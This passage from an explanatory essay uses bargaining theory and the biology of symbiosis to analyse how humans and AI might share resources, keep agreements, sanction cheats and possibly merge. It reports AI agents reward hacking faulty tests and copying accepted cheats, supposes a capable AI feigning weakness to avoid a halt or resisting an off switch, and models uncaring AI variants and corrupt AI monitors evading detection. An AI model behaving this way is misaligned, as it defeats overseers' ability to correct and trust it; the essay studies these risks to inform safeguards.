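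People and AI might disagree about who would win a conflict. States can judge each other by past wars and the size of their armies, but nobody has fought an AI, and a score on a multiple-choice test is little guide to how it would fare. Goldstein grants that an uncertain outcome isn't enough to make the two sides disagree, since both might estimate the same odds. He expects them to disagree because AI may analyse evidence differently, and because many people may assume that AI will always be docile. One reply is that developers can test an AI thousands of times before they release it, whereas a state can't test an enemy's army. But Mohseni points out that if evidence of high capability triggers a halt, a capable system gains by appearing weaker.

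Goldstein also expects large shifts in power. AI improves with more data and computing power, sometimes gains abilities suddenly, and may speed up its own improvement. The sudden gains worry him most, because Fearon later found that rational sides may still be able to reach agreements while power shifts continuously. Some of the terms humans and AI would bargain over would also change the balance of power. Accepting an off switch would make an AI weaker, and winning the right to improve itself would make it stronger. Finland faced a similar difficulty in 1939, when it refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to demand more.

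AI's measured abilities have mostly risen fast but fairly steadily, which gives some hope that humans and AI could bargain gradually. But power may not shift as steadily as test results do. An AI that can do 99% of the work it depends on still needs people, and learning the last 1% could suddenly end that need.

If a conflict did start, Goldstein thinks it might be unusually hard to contain. Armies often respect limits that both sides recognise without negotiating, such as a river or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. Many work because both sides have similar things to lose. For example, each side may avoid bombing the other's cities to protect its own. An AI might have no cities or civilians, and its data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating such similarities, for instance by giving AI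 its own territory or matching each human city to a cluster of computers. An AI trained on human writing would at least recognise the limits people use, but it might have no reason to respect them.

The two sides also probably wouldn't be "AI" and "humanity". Goldstein replies that a war wouldn't require an AI government, since a large AI corporation or a swarm of identical agents could fight one. But rival companies and governments currently run the most capable systems, so a conflict between groups of people who each have AI seems at least as likely as one between AI and humanity. Power also often shifts without war, and the political scientist Jack Levy has argued that fear of decline is rarely enough to cause one. The theory gives us good reason to expect mistrust, but we can't infer from it how likely a war is.

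### When people would halt AI's development

People who still control the data centres could act on this mistrust without a war, by stopping AI development. Mohseni models this choice in two periods. People first reach an agreement with an AI of modest capability. They can then halt its development, and both sides keep that agreement. If they let development continue, they must bargain again with an AI that is more capable and may need them less. Mohseni calls a halt inefficient if some later division of resources would leave one side better off than halting and neither side worse off.

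In his example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100, and technology more than triples the productivity of resources humans hold. He solved the model for 1,681 combinations of the AI's later independence and bargaining power. The last two columns of the table follow from his formulas.

| The AI's alignment | Later states in which people halt inefficiently | Share people need later to match today | Share the AI would leave them if it needed nothing from them and bargained perfectly |
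|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 19% | At most 2% |
| 0.8 | 86% | 30% | At most 2% |
| 0.99 | 43% | 30% | 23% |
| 0.998 | 0% | 30% | 39% |

Moderate alignment makes matters worse in this example because it improves people's lives today much more than it improves the bargain they can get later. An AI with an alignment of 0.8 leaves people all the resources in the first period, when it can't do much with them itself. To be as well off later, people would need 30% of the resources, compared with 19% if the AI had never cared about them. By then the AI is 50 times as capable, so keeping resources is worth far more to it, but it cares about people only as much as before. Its care raises the largest share it would agree to give them by at most four percentage points, while the share they need rises by eleven.

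At an alignment of 0.99, the AI would leave people 23% of the resources out of care alone, which is less than the 30% they need. Bargaining makes up the difference in over half of the later states. At 0.998, care alone gives people more than enough, so they never halt.

Like Mohseni's earlier percentages, these figures are not probabilities. The finding that alignment must be very high depends on his assumption that the AI has use for more and more resources as its capability grows. He also assumes that people can halt development everywhere and keep today's terms. In practice, one country might halt while another continued, so people might be unable to halt development everywhere even when they had good reason to.

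### Trade that both sides expect to end

Trade gives both sides a reason to keep their agreement, but perhaps only while they expect the trade to continue. Scholars have long disagreed about whether trade between states prevents war by making it costly or encourages war by making states vulnerable. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay, finds considerable evidence for both views. The political scientist Dale Copeland tried to reconcile them in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argued that states that depend on trade keep the peace if they expect the trade to continue, and become more willing to fight if they expect to lose it.

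Copeland's best-known case is Japan in 1941. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a few months later. Copeland thinks the opposite happened at the end of the Cold War, when better prospects for trade with the West encouraged Soviet leaders to cooperate. He also describes a spiral in which each state tries to depend less on the other, which makes both more doubtful that trade will last.

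Copeland examined 40 periods of crisis or war between great powers from 1790 to 1991 and found support for his theory in about 87% of the relevant ones. Benjamin Fordham disputes this evidence in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016). He objects that the sample leaves out long peaceful relationships, such as that between Britain and the United States after 1896, so it can't show how often trade kept the peace. He also points out that assassinations and other pressures had helped put uncompromising men in charge of Japan, and that different leaders might have chosen differently. But he accepts Copeland's central idea that expectations about future trade matter.

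That idea is enough to cause trouble for an exchange mutualism. AI companies openly aim to automate the work that people now do for AI, so people can foresee the end of their side of the trade well before it happens. Copeland's theory implies that the danger comes mainly from the more dependent side, which would increasingly be people. Their efforts to protect themselves could also start a spiral, because an AI with goals of its own might resist any attempt to do without it.

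### Making commitments early

Mohseni recommends committing AI to future terms while people can still halt its development. This might be done with hardware that stops working without regular human approval, or with a contract backed by legal rights for AI. People will get better terms if they negotiate early, because the terms will reflect each side's bargaining power at the time. But the hardware or contract would later have to restrain an AI that might be able to outthink whoever enforces it. It would also have to bind AI systems that don't exist yet, because a promise from one model means little if its successor has different goals.

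Limiting the change in power may be easier than writing a promise that will hold after it. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain from giving up some sources of its new strength, because its rivals then have less reason to attack. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. Governments could similarly require each new data centre to come with a transfer of chips or power stations to public control. In the example with 200 units of income, the transfers would only have to keep people's later chance of winning above 30%. Goldstein's proposal to cap the growth of AI's capabilities would also make each shift in power smaller.

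### Exchanging hostages

*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) studies how trading partners can support an agreement with hostages, meaning anything valuable that a partner would lose by cheating. For example, an employee who buys a house near a new job has more to lose by leaving, which gives the employer more reason to pay for training. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) shows in a simple model that a hostage is enough to prevent cheating if it is worth more to its giver than the gain from cheating.

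Suppose an AI would get 60 units by keeping an agreement and 90 by breaking it. It would do better to keep the agreement if breaking it also meant losing a hostage worth more than 30 units to it. If the AI became ten times as productive, those payoffs would rise to 600 and 900, and the hostage would need to be worth more than 300. A fixed sum of money would soon be too small. A fixed fraction of the AI's computing power, which people could switch off, might grow in value fast enough.

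A medieval example shows two ways that holding a hostage can fail to enforce a promise. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells how John Marshal, an English nobleman, gave King Stephen his son William as security for a promise. John broke the promise, and when the king threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. The king couldn't bring himself to kill William. An AI that can copy itself may care as little about losing one copy. And if the computers that people hold as security also run their hospitals, people may be as reluctant as Stephen to carry out their threat.

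Williamson was writing about mutual commitments. People who can no longer manage without AI have given it a hostage and received none in return, so their dependence doesn't make the AI's promises more reliable.

### Keeping essential work in human hands

People could also try to keep AI from becoming more independent by reserving some essential work for themselves. Businesses sometimes do something similar. The economist Matthew Ellman describes evidence that trading partners deliberately choose technologies, contracts and forms of ownership that make them less productive if they separate, even when this lowers their normal output. An AI industry that relied on human engineers to repair its power stations would likewise lose more from a break with humans.

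Banning AI from certain jobs wouldn't be enough to keep it dependent on people. New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949 and kept the ban for decades, which preserved jobs for attendants but gave them little leverage, since any driver could learn to use a pump in minutes. An AI might also ignore the ban if the agreement broke down. To keep it dependent, people would have to make sure it lacked the robots, the access or the knowledge to take over those jobs quickly.

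Companies would be under constant pressure to stop reserving work for humans. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One automates everything and grows by 50% a year, while the other has humans do its repairs and grows by 45%. After ten years the first company will be 40% larger. Customers and investors will probably prefer it, and a government that requires its own companies to reserve work for humans may worry about foreign competitors. Some of the reserved work would also be dangerous or dull, so the people doing it might want machines to take over.

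An international agreement could remove some of this pressure, but it would have its own commitment problem, because a country that secretly automated first could gain a lasting lead. Inspectors could count repair robots more easily than they could check an AI's knowledge. General-purpose robots would be harder to regulate, since a software update might enable a machine built to stack shelves to repair a power station.

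## What stops one partner from exploiting the other?

Any company that secretly broke an agreement to reserve work for humans would benefit, and in many natural partnerships one partner could also gain by cheating. The bacteria in a soybean's roots, for example, use a lot of energy to fix nitrogen, which means turning nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. A bacterium that stopped could put that energy into its own growth while its neighbours kept the plant alive. Yet most of these bacteria keep supplying nitrogen. Biologists explain this mainly by partner choice, sanctions and shared fate, and people could use versions of all three with AI.

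### Partner choice, sanctions and shared fate

An organism uses *partner choice* when it selects a good partner before investing much in it. Legumes such as soybeans exchange chemical signals with soil bacteria and admit only compatible ones into their roots. *Host-imposed control mechanisms in legume–rhizobia symbiosis* (Porter, Dupin and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that some legumes house more of the bacteria that help them most. But the bacteria fix nitrogen only once they are inside the root, so the plant has to choose them by their signals. A strain can therefore evolve to supply less nitrogen while producing the same signals. When researchers disabled a strain's ability to fix nitrogen and changed nothing else, legumes typically admitted it about as readily as before.

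People exercise partner choice when they test an AI model before using it. But a model that behaves well in tests and worse afterwards will pass, so people also need a way to respond to how it behaves in use.

Sanctions are such a response. In 2003 the biologist Toby Kiers and three colleagues tested whether soybeans impose them. To compare bacteria that supplied nitrogen with otherwise identical bacteria that supplied almost none, they replaced the nitrogen in the air around some of the roots with argon, an inert gas. This cut the bacteria's nitrogen fixation to about 1% of normal.

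Kiers and her colleagues did this to whole plants, to one half of a plant's roots, and to single nodules, the small swellings on the roots that house the bacteria. At each scale, the bacteria in argon multiplied less than those in ordinary air, with an overall loss of about half their reproductive success. The single-nodule trials are the most telling, because when two nodules of equal size on the same plant were given different air for ten days, the plant penalised one while supporting the other. Within 48 hours the non-fixing nodules had become less permeable to oxygen, so the plant may have been cutting off their supply.

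A real cheat might do better than the bacteria in argon. Porter and colleagues point out that without nitrogen, those bacteria made hydrogen gas instead, which still used much of the energy that cooperating takes. A real cheat would save that energy. It also isn't clear whether the bacteria's numbers fell because of the lack of oxygen. Nodules often contain more than one strain, so a plant that starves a whole nodule harms the good bacteria along with the bad, although some legumes seem able to shut down individual cells inside a nodule.

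In a follow-up, Kiers (2006) let bacteria fix nitrogen at about 1%, 17%, 33%, 50% or 100% of their potential, and found that plants penalized them more heavily the less they fixed. Adding nitrate to the soil made the penalties harsher. One likely reason is that a plant with another source of nitrogen can more easily do without a nodule. People who can still do a job without AI are in a similar position. For example, a hospital whose staff can work without a model can withdraw a bad one and stay open.

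Legumes also seem to compare their partners. Porter and colleagues report strong evidence that a plant penalises a mediocre strain if it also houses a better one, but not if the other strain is worse. A customer with only one AI supplier cannot make this comparison. Porter and colleagues add that some crops may have become worse at sanctioning after generations of breeding and heavy fertiliser use, so a partner that rarely needs to punish may lose the ability.

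*Shared fate* makes punishment less necessary. If a bacterium can pass only from a parent to its offspring, it does best when its host has many healthy offspring. *Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis* (Sachs, Skophammer and Regus, 2011) describes how hosts have captured helpful bacteria in this way many times. But shared fate protects only the part of the host that the bacterium relies on. Wolbachia bacteria, for example, pass only through females, so they can gain by killing males. An AI that one hospital had trained, and that nobody else could run, would largely share that hospital's fate, whereas a model with a million business customers loses little when one of them fails.

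### Do mutualisms usually collapse?

In a 2006 review, Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms looked at how mutualisms end. A partner may become a parasite, leave and live independently, or die out. Sachs and Simms examined family trees that biologists had built from genes and found that mutualists had seldom become parasites, the outcome theorists had worried about most. Mutualists had more often gone back to living without their partners.

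Megan Frederickson argued in 2017 that biologists had exaggerated how fragile mutualisms are. She found little evidence that cheating makes them break down, and pointed out that partners' interests often coincide. For example, a bacterium usually gets more food from a thriving plant than from a sick one. *Cheaters must prosper* (2015) supports her on cheating. It counts a partner as a cheat only if it does better by giving less, and finds many reports of poor partners but very little data showing that any of them benefited. Some bacteria that supply little nitrogen, for instance, may not be cheating but just be bad at supplying it.

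Mutualisms sometimes break down. Most plants get minerals from fungi in their roots, but *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* identifies about 25 separate times that seed plants completely abandoned this arrangement. The break lasted only where the plant had partnered with other organisms in its roots or had evolved another way to get nutrients. The Molecular Ecologist's *Microbial mutualists parted ways with this host plant* (2020) reports that bacteria living with one wild legume have also repeatedly stopped helping it, although a strong majority of those found close to its roots still do.

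This record suggests that people should worry more about an AI that has found a replacement for them than about one that cheats while it still needs them. That fits Mohseni's finding that trade fails as independence rises. The record is weaker evidence that cheating is harmless, because biologists can study only mutualisms that lasted long enough to leave descendants. Legumes also had tens of millions of years to evolve their sanctions, but people would have to design theirs while AI changes every few months.

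### How uncaring AI systems could spread

The mix of AI systems in use can shift even if no single system changes its goals. Mohseni works out when uncaring systems would replace caring ones in a population, assuming that each variant grows in proportion to the resources it keeps.

Each variant starts a round with one unit of resources. A caring variant leaves a share x to people and keeps 1 − x. An uncaring variant leaves them nothing, but monitors detect it with probability q and then remove a fraction σ of its resources, so on average it keeps 1 − σq. The uncaring variant grows faster if

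1 − σq > 1 − x, which is the same as σq < x.

In other words, uncaring variants spread if the expected sanction is smaller than the share that caring variants leave to people.

Suppose a caring variant leaves a tenth of its resources to people, while an uncaring variant leaves them nothing but loses half of its resources if monitors detect it. If monitors detect it 15% of the time, the uncaring variant keeps 92.5% of its resources on average while the caring variant keeps 90%, so the uncaring variant spreads. At a detection rate of 30%, it keeps only 85% and dies out. The two kinds do equally well at a detection rate of 20%.

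A variant with a small advantage spreads slowly. If each variant's numbers are multiplied every generation by the amount it keeps, an uncaring variant with a detection rate of 15% would need about 168 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half, compared with about 44 if there were no sanctions.

More generous AI systems need stronger protection, because an uncaring variant saves more by not matching their generosity.

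| Share caring variants leave to people | Detection rate needed if the penalty is half of a variant's resources | Detection rate needed if the penalty is everything |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 20% | 10% |
| One third | 67% | 33% |
| 60% | Impossible | 60% |

In the bargaining example, people need a third of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. In that case, the threat of losing half its resources would deter an uncaring AI variant from exploiting people only if monitors caught it more than two thirds of the time.

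People will probably rely on AI to do much of this monitoring, since it can read far more than they can. Mohseni considers what happens if the monitors come from the same population as the systems they watch, and uncaring monitors report nobody. Detection then falls as uncaring variants spread. In the example with a 30% detection rate, the rate drops to 20% once a third of the population is uncaring, which brings the expected sanction down to 0.1. Uncaring variants die out if their share is below one third, but take over if it is above that, because every new one makes the rest harder to catch. If detection started at 60%, the tipping point would be two thirds.

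He therefore recommends monitors from outside the population. People could use a different developer's model, or a simpler one they understand better, though an outside monitor may struggle to keep up. In one of his simulations, 80% of variants start with an alignment of 0.99 or more and 1% don't care at all. Detection gets about 90 times worse as capability grows a thousandfold. If the mix of variants never changes, people on average fall below their pre-AI baseline when AI's independence reaches 0.78. With slow selection among variants this happens at 0.71, and with fast selection at 0.36. Mutualism lasts longer in the simulation if detection stays as good as it was at the start.

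### Why one caring AI may not be enough

Even if every AI cares about people to some extent, each may leave the helping to others, because an AI that wants people to do well is satisfied no matter who helps them. People's welfare is then similar to what economists call a public good. A lighthouse is a standard example, since every ship can use the light whether or not the ship's owner helped build the lighthouse.

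In Mohseni's model, an AI gives to people only if every AI that cares more has already given all it has. The most caring systems therefore give first and grow slowest. In an invented example, AI systems A and B each have half a unit of resources. Together they produce one unit a round, divided in proportion to their resources, and each adds what it keeps to its resources. A wants people to get 40% of the output, and B wants them to get 30%.

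| Round | A's share of output | A gives | B gives | People get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 27% | 27% | 3% | 30% |

B gives nothing at first because people already have more than it wants for them. By the third round A has fallen so far behind that it can't bring people's share up to even 30% alone, and B makes up the difference. From then on people get what B, the less caring AI, is willing to give. If B didn't care about people at all, their share would keep falling towards zero. Mohseni concludes that every AI with substantial resources has to be aligned, since one very generous system can't make up for the others indefinitely.

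The caring AI in this example decides one round at a time, which is a poor strategy. It could keep as much as its rival for many rounds and give to people later from a much larger stock, or it could spend some of its resources on restraining uncaring systems. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised the general problem at the workshop where MacInnes and Patell spoke, asking whether anyone can compete with "Locusts", which use all their resources to copy themselves as fast as possible. A patient AI perhaps could compete, but people would get little while they waited, and monitors would have trouble telling a caring AI that was saving up from one that meant to keep everything.

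### Cheating among AI agents

Nobody has yet observed uncaring AI systems outgrowing caring ones, but there is evidence on how cheating spreads among AI agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent. Every agent got a programming problem with a set of tests, including a faulty one that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass particular tests. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the fault, or they could reward hack, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading, by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

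When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. Among agents who saw a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A third of team agents cheated in the opening round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

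Rejecting cheats helped, but many agents still cheated. In one experiment, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, which cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

In Mohseni's model, detecting 99% of uncaring variants would be more than enough to stop them if each one caught lost half its resources. Vaid's agents had no resources to lose. Correct code also failed the automatic check in most of the experiments, so an agent whose cheat was rejected would have been no worse off than an honest one. A soybean's sanctions work because they leave a cheating bacterium with fewer descendants than a cooperating one. A label that only records disapproval is a much weaker sanction, and the rejected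 code showed other agents how to pass the test.

Vaid's experiments show a way for cheating to spread that Mohseni's model leaves out. Mohseni's variants have fixed goals, and the uncaring ones take over by growing faster. Most of Vaid's agents were copies of a single OpenAI model, and their behaviour changed because of what they read. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

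But the cheating habit didn't persist the way an uncaring goal would. When the agents in these networks moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated. In another experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. The 70% figure fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Clearing an agent's memory may therefore undo much of the damage, at least if developers don't train new models on the accepted cheats.

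The results are less informative about the tipping point, which depends on monitors that have become corrupt themselves, for instance after seeing many cheats succeed. The experiment wasn't designed to produce such monitors. Its reviewer did catch nearly every cheat despite being the same model as the agents it reviewed, which is encouraging for people who hope to use AI as a monitor.

Some results suggest that acting early helps. When an honest agent posted a warning about a cheat, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had yet labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it. Cheating also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one in another study,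 so a customer can't safely choose by brand.

### Natural selection or domestication?

Mohseni's result on invasion depends on his assumption that the variants that keep the most will spread the most. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the fullest case for expecting something like this. Natural selection occurs when variants differ, pass on their features, and spread at different rates, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions. He imagines some companies telling their AI never to break the law, and less scrupulous ones telling theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of AI has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it.

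Hendrycks calls the winners selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which he co-wrote, uses the word for traits that expand AI's influence at people's expense, whether or not the AI has selfish feelings. An AI that helped people build smarter successors that they understood less well would count, even if everyone involved was pleased with it. He also expects selection among AI systems to be fast. At today's pace of a few major models a year from each developer, 168 generations would take decades, but they could pass in a day if AI systems copied and modified themselves every few minutes, as he thinks they might.

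The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that selection becomes less like the process that made wild animals selfish as intelligent agents do more to plan and direct it. They grant that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but they compare it to domestication. Breeders made dogs friendly and obedient by choosing which ones had puppies, and AI developers can likewise choose helpful and unaggressive systems. On this view, even ruthless competition between companies needn't produce selfish AI, because the companies are competing to sell something customers want.

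Mohseni's model can describe both positions, since retiring a variant is a sanction. A breeder who never breeds from a dog that bites imposes the maximum penalty. If developers retired every uncaring variant they recognised, and caring variants left a tenth of their resources to people, developers would need to recognise only one uncaring variant in ten. Boudry and Friederich in effect assume that developers can recognise at least that many.

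Breeders can tell which dogs bite, but a developer may find it much harder to tell which AI cuts corners when nobody is looking, and one that gets away with it will seem like the better product. In Vaid's experiments, people designed every part of the selection, including the rule against cheating, yet their automatic check approved the cheats and rejected correct work. The same error occurred in a real product when users' approval rewarded flattery in an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which is how domestication is supposed to work, but a fault that users couldn't see would have been harder to notice.

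In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry describes natural selection as a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and says it works as well in software as in living things. In summarizing his case, Human Progress warns against letting AI systems evolve in uncontrolled, competitive environments. So Boudry and Hendrycks agree about what would be dangerous, and disagree mainly about whether people will keep control of which systems spread.

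People still have most of that control in 2026, but they may lose more of it as AI takes over more of the research. If they do, the comparison with dog breeding will fit less well. One remedy Hendrycks discusses is an "AI Leviathan", a group of cooperative AI systems that would restrain selfish ones. If its members came from the population they policed, the Leviathan would be vulnerable to the tipping point in Mohseni's model, so people would still need an independent way to check it.

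## Could humans and AI become inseparable, and on whose terms?

A soybean plant can cut off a bad root nodule because it can live without that nodule. If people and AI could no longer live without each other, it would be harder for either to punish the other, but neither could leave. This mutual dependence may appeal to people who fear that AI will stop needing them.

Lock-in would change what people could bargain for. In the invented example, people had 100 units of income before AI, and the two sides now produce 500 together. The table compares this example with a version in which a breakdown would leave both sides with nothing.

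| | AI could manage alone | Neither could |
|---|---|---|
| AI's income after a breakdown | 400 | 0 |
| People's income after a breakdown | 60 | 0 |
| What people could get from a deal | 60 to 100 | 0 to 500 |
| What they get if the two sides split the gains equally | 80 | 250 |
| What they get if the AI takes 90% of the gains | 64 | 50 |

Lock-in raises the maximum people could get but lowers the minimum. They would do far better with lock-in than without it if they bargained as well as the AI, but their income would fall below its pre-AI level if the AI took more than 80% of the gains. Lock-in by itself guarantees them no more than the working share.

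### How two cells became one

The best-known case of two organisms becoming inseparable produced our own cells. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, descend from free-living bacteria. Well over a billion years ago, some began living inside another microbe, an archaeon, and the pair eventually became the complex cell from which all animals, plants and fungi descend. The partners lost the ability to live apart, most of the bacterium's genes moved to the host or disappeared, and the two began to reproduce together.

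A bacterium inside a cell gets many of its supplies from the host, so it can safely lose genes it would need outside. Hosts can lose their independence too, as the infected amoebae did. *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis* (Sullivan, 2017) describes one way this could happen. A bacterium slightly disrupts a process in the host's cells, the host evolves a correction, and the corrected process then works only if the bacterium is there. For example, the embryos of one leafhopper fail to grow abdominal segments if researchers remove its bacteria, though its ancestors probably grew abdomens long before they carried those bacteria. Sullivan compares this to a Florida university that built a football stadium without drinking fountains and sold bottled water there.

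Gene transfer makes separation much harder. When bacteria inside a cell die, fragments of their DNA sometimes end up in the host's chromosomes. If the host starts using a transferred gene to make a protein and delivers that protein to the surviving bacteria, they can lose their own copy of the gene without harm. Human mitochondria use more than 1,000 kinds of protein but carry the genes for only 13 of them.

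To become a single individual, the partners also have to reproduce together. Figs and their wasps, Licklider's model for people and computers, depend heavily on each other, but each still has its own offspring. *The Evolution of Dependence and Cohesion in Incipient Endosymbioses* (Athreya, Czuppon and Gokhale, 2025) counts a pair as a new individual only when neither partner can live or reproduce without the other. In the paper's mathematical model, dependence evolves only if the environment can support enough of the pairs, and in the early stages it evolves faster than joint reproduction. If people and AI followed the same order, people could become unable to do without AI long before the two merged.

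In the basic version of this model, the partner that evolves faster becomes fully dependent, while the slower one keeps some ability to live alone. AI changes much faster than people do, which might favour people, but the model doesn't include developers' deliberate efforts to make AI need people less. The result also may not hold if one partner sometimes dies while the two are together, because both can then become fully dependent.

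How much a host depends on its partner seems to vary more with the kind of help it gets than with how long the partnership has lasted. Fisher and colleagues found no significant link between dependence and age in the 54 partnerships whose age they could estimate. But hosts lost 61% of their fitness when researchers removed inherited bacteria that supplied nutrients, about three times what they lost when researchers removed inherited bacteria that protected against enemies. These are only correlations, and an experiment can misjudge a protector's value if it exposes the host to too many or too few enemies. Still, the results suggest that people would find it harder to give up AI they rely on every day, for example to distribute food, than AI they keep for emergencies.

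### Could people and AI become one individual?

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that people and AI could merge in a similar way. They use "individual" to mean a unit that natural selection can act on as a whole, such as a cell or a beehive. Such a unit need not have a single mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what more it would take for a human–AI pair to have one.

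Rainey and Hochberg imagine an AI spread throughout society that advises people, mediates between them and learns from them. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, says people would supply reproduction and energy while the AI served as the information hub. It lists early signs of this, including AI's influence on people's choice of partner and career, and their growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions.

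Natural selection could act on human–AI pairs only if the pairs differed from one another, produced new pairs, and passed on their differences, and if some of those differences helped a pair leave more descendants. In an earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey argued that meeting these conditions would take surprisingly little. For example, a law could require parents to copy the contents of their AI devices to their children's devices. If one family's AI gave unusually good health advice, more of that family's children might survive, and they would inherit the AI along with their parents' genes.

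An experiment in the 2023 paper shows how an outside rule can make separate organisms behave like a unit. Researchers grew mixtures of red and green bacteria in 60 small wells. Every two days they kept 30 mixtures and used each to start two new ones. When they chose the 30 at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they chose the 30 closest to an even mix, both colours survived.

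The researchers' rule held the partnership together. The experiment didn't show that the bacteria had evolved to cooperate, though Rainey expects they eventually would. A government that made the rules for inheriting AI would have power over families similar to the researchers' power over the bacteria, and Rainey worries that political or religious groups could use that power to steer people's behaviour.

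Rainey argues that people and AI could adapt to each other much faster than people and hammers, because an AI can learn from people and influence them immediately, while a hammer barely responds to its user. Rainey is responding to the objection that AI is just another tool, and that people have passed down hammers for thousands of years without merging with them.

AI also differs from the ancestor of mitochondria in that people made it. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) considers cases in which a lineage produces a new component itself and later inherits it as part of a larger individual. Something that starts inside a lineage can also come to harm it. A contagious cancer in Tasmanian devils, for example, began as one animal's cells and now spreads from devil to devil as a separate lineage.

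Rainey thinks today's language models don't form a new individual with people. They persist and improve as developers retrain them, but they don't reproduce. They therefore change the conditions in which people evolve without creating human–AI pairs that have offspring. AI that reproduced by itself could become a partner as the bacterium did, and AI that parents passed to their children could become part of human inheritance. The paper doesn't predict either outcome, as the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) points out.

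Companies may be better candidates than families. They vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily have offspring. Rainey suggests AI could change this. If AI systems held a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, someone could copy the systems to a new site and hire new people to work with them. Competition would then favour the combinations of people and AI that copied themselves most reliably, and companies would tend to keep employees who followed the AI's routines.

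| Condition | A person and a personal AI | A company and its AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs differ | Partly, though most people use the same few models | Yes |
| Pairs produce new pairs | No | Seldom, though franchises come close |
| New pairs resemble the old ones | Hardly, since few children inherit their parents' AI | Possibly, because software and instructions are easy to copy |
| Some pairs leave more descendants because of how they work together | No evidence | Little evidence, since successful companies mostly grow instead |

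The family version has a timing problem because selection among families would take many human generations, and AI may change beyond recognition within one. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT less than two years after releasing it. Selection among companies could be much faster, since a company could copy its AI to a new branch in days.

On 17 and 18 September 2026, the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, held a working group on "symbiogenesis", the merging of organisms into new forms of life. According to the institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?*, the group asked whether symbiogenesis could be a useful alternative to seeing AI as either a ruler or a tool. The sociologist James Evans, one of the organisers, called the approach promising. The group plans to write a position paper and is seeking funding to study combined human–AI systems.

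Google paid for part of the meeting, and two of the four organisers work there. That doesn't make the idea wrong, but a company that sells AI would benefit if people came to think of AI as part of themselves. The alternative may also be less different than it sounds, because one partner can still dominate the other after a merger.

### Who would control the pair?

The archaeon gave rise to the complex cell's nucleus, which holds nearly all the genes and regulates the rest of the cell. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. Rainey's 2026 paper warns that people could end up like mitochondria, "relegated to an essential but subordinate role". Having made AI would not protect them, because selection would favour whatever helped the pair as a whole, no matter which partner came first.

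Training AI on what a company's employees know closely resembles gene transfer from a bacterium to its host. The employees lose nothing at first, just as the bacterium loses nothing when the host gains a copy of one of its genes. The loss comes only if the employees' skills then die out. People who kept practising could share their knowledge with AI without coming to depend on the AI's copy.

In a 2017 article subtitled "The feeling is not mutual", Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon questioned the common assumption that both organisms benefit when one lives permanently inside the other. Zachar and Boza (2020), in *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, likewise warn against assuming that the union that produced mitochondria benefited both sides from the start.

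The answer depends partly on what the arrangement is compared with. *Endosymbiosis* (2022), a textbook chapter that cites Keeling and McCutcheon, notes that even the benefits and harms of the mitochondrial symbiosis are uncertain for this reason. A mitochondrion would die outside the cell, but it is much harder to determine whether it does better than its free-living ancestors did. For people, the equivalent comparisons are with how they would fare if the arrangement ended (the disagreement point) and how they fared before AI (the pre-AI baseline).

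The interests of a host and its symbiont can also directly conflict. In *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*, Lowe, Minter and colleagues studied a single-celled host that keeps algae inside it. In brighter light, the partnership benefited the host more but also harmed the algae more. They concluded that the host was exploiting the algae.

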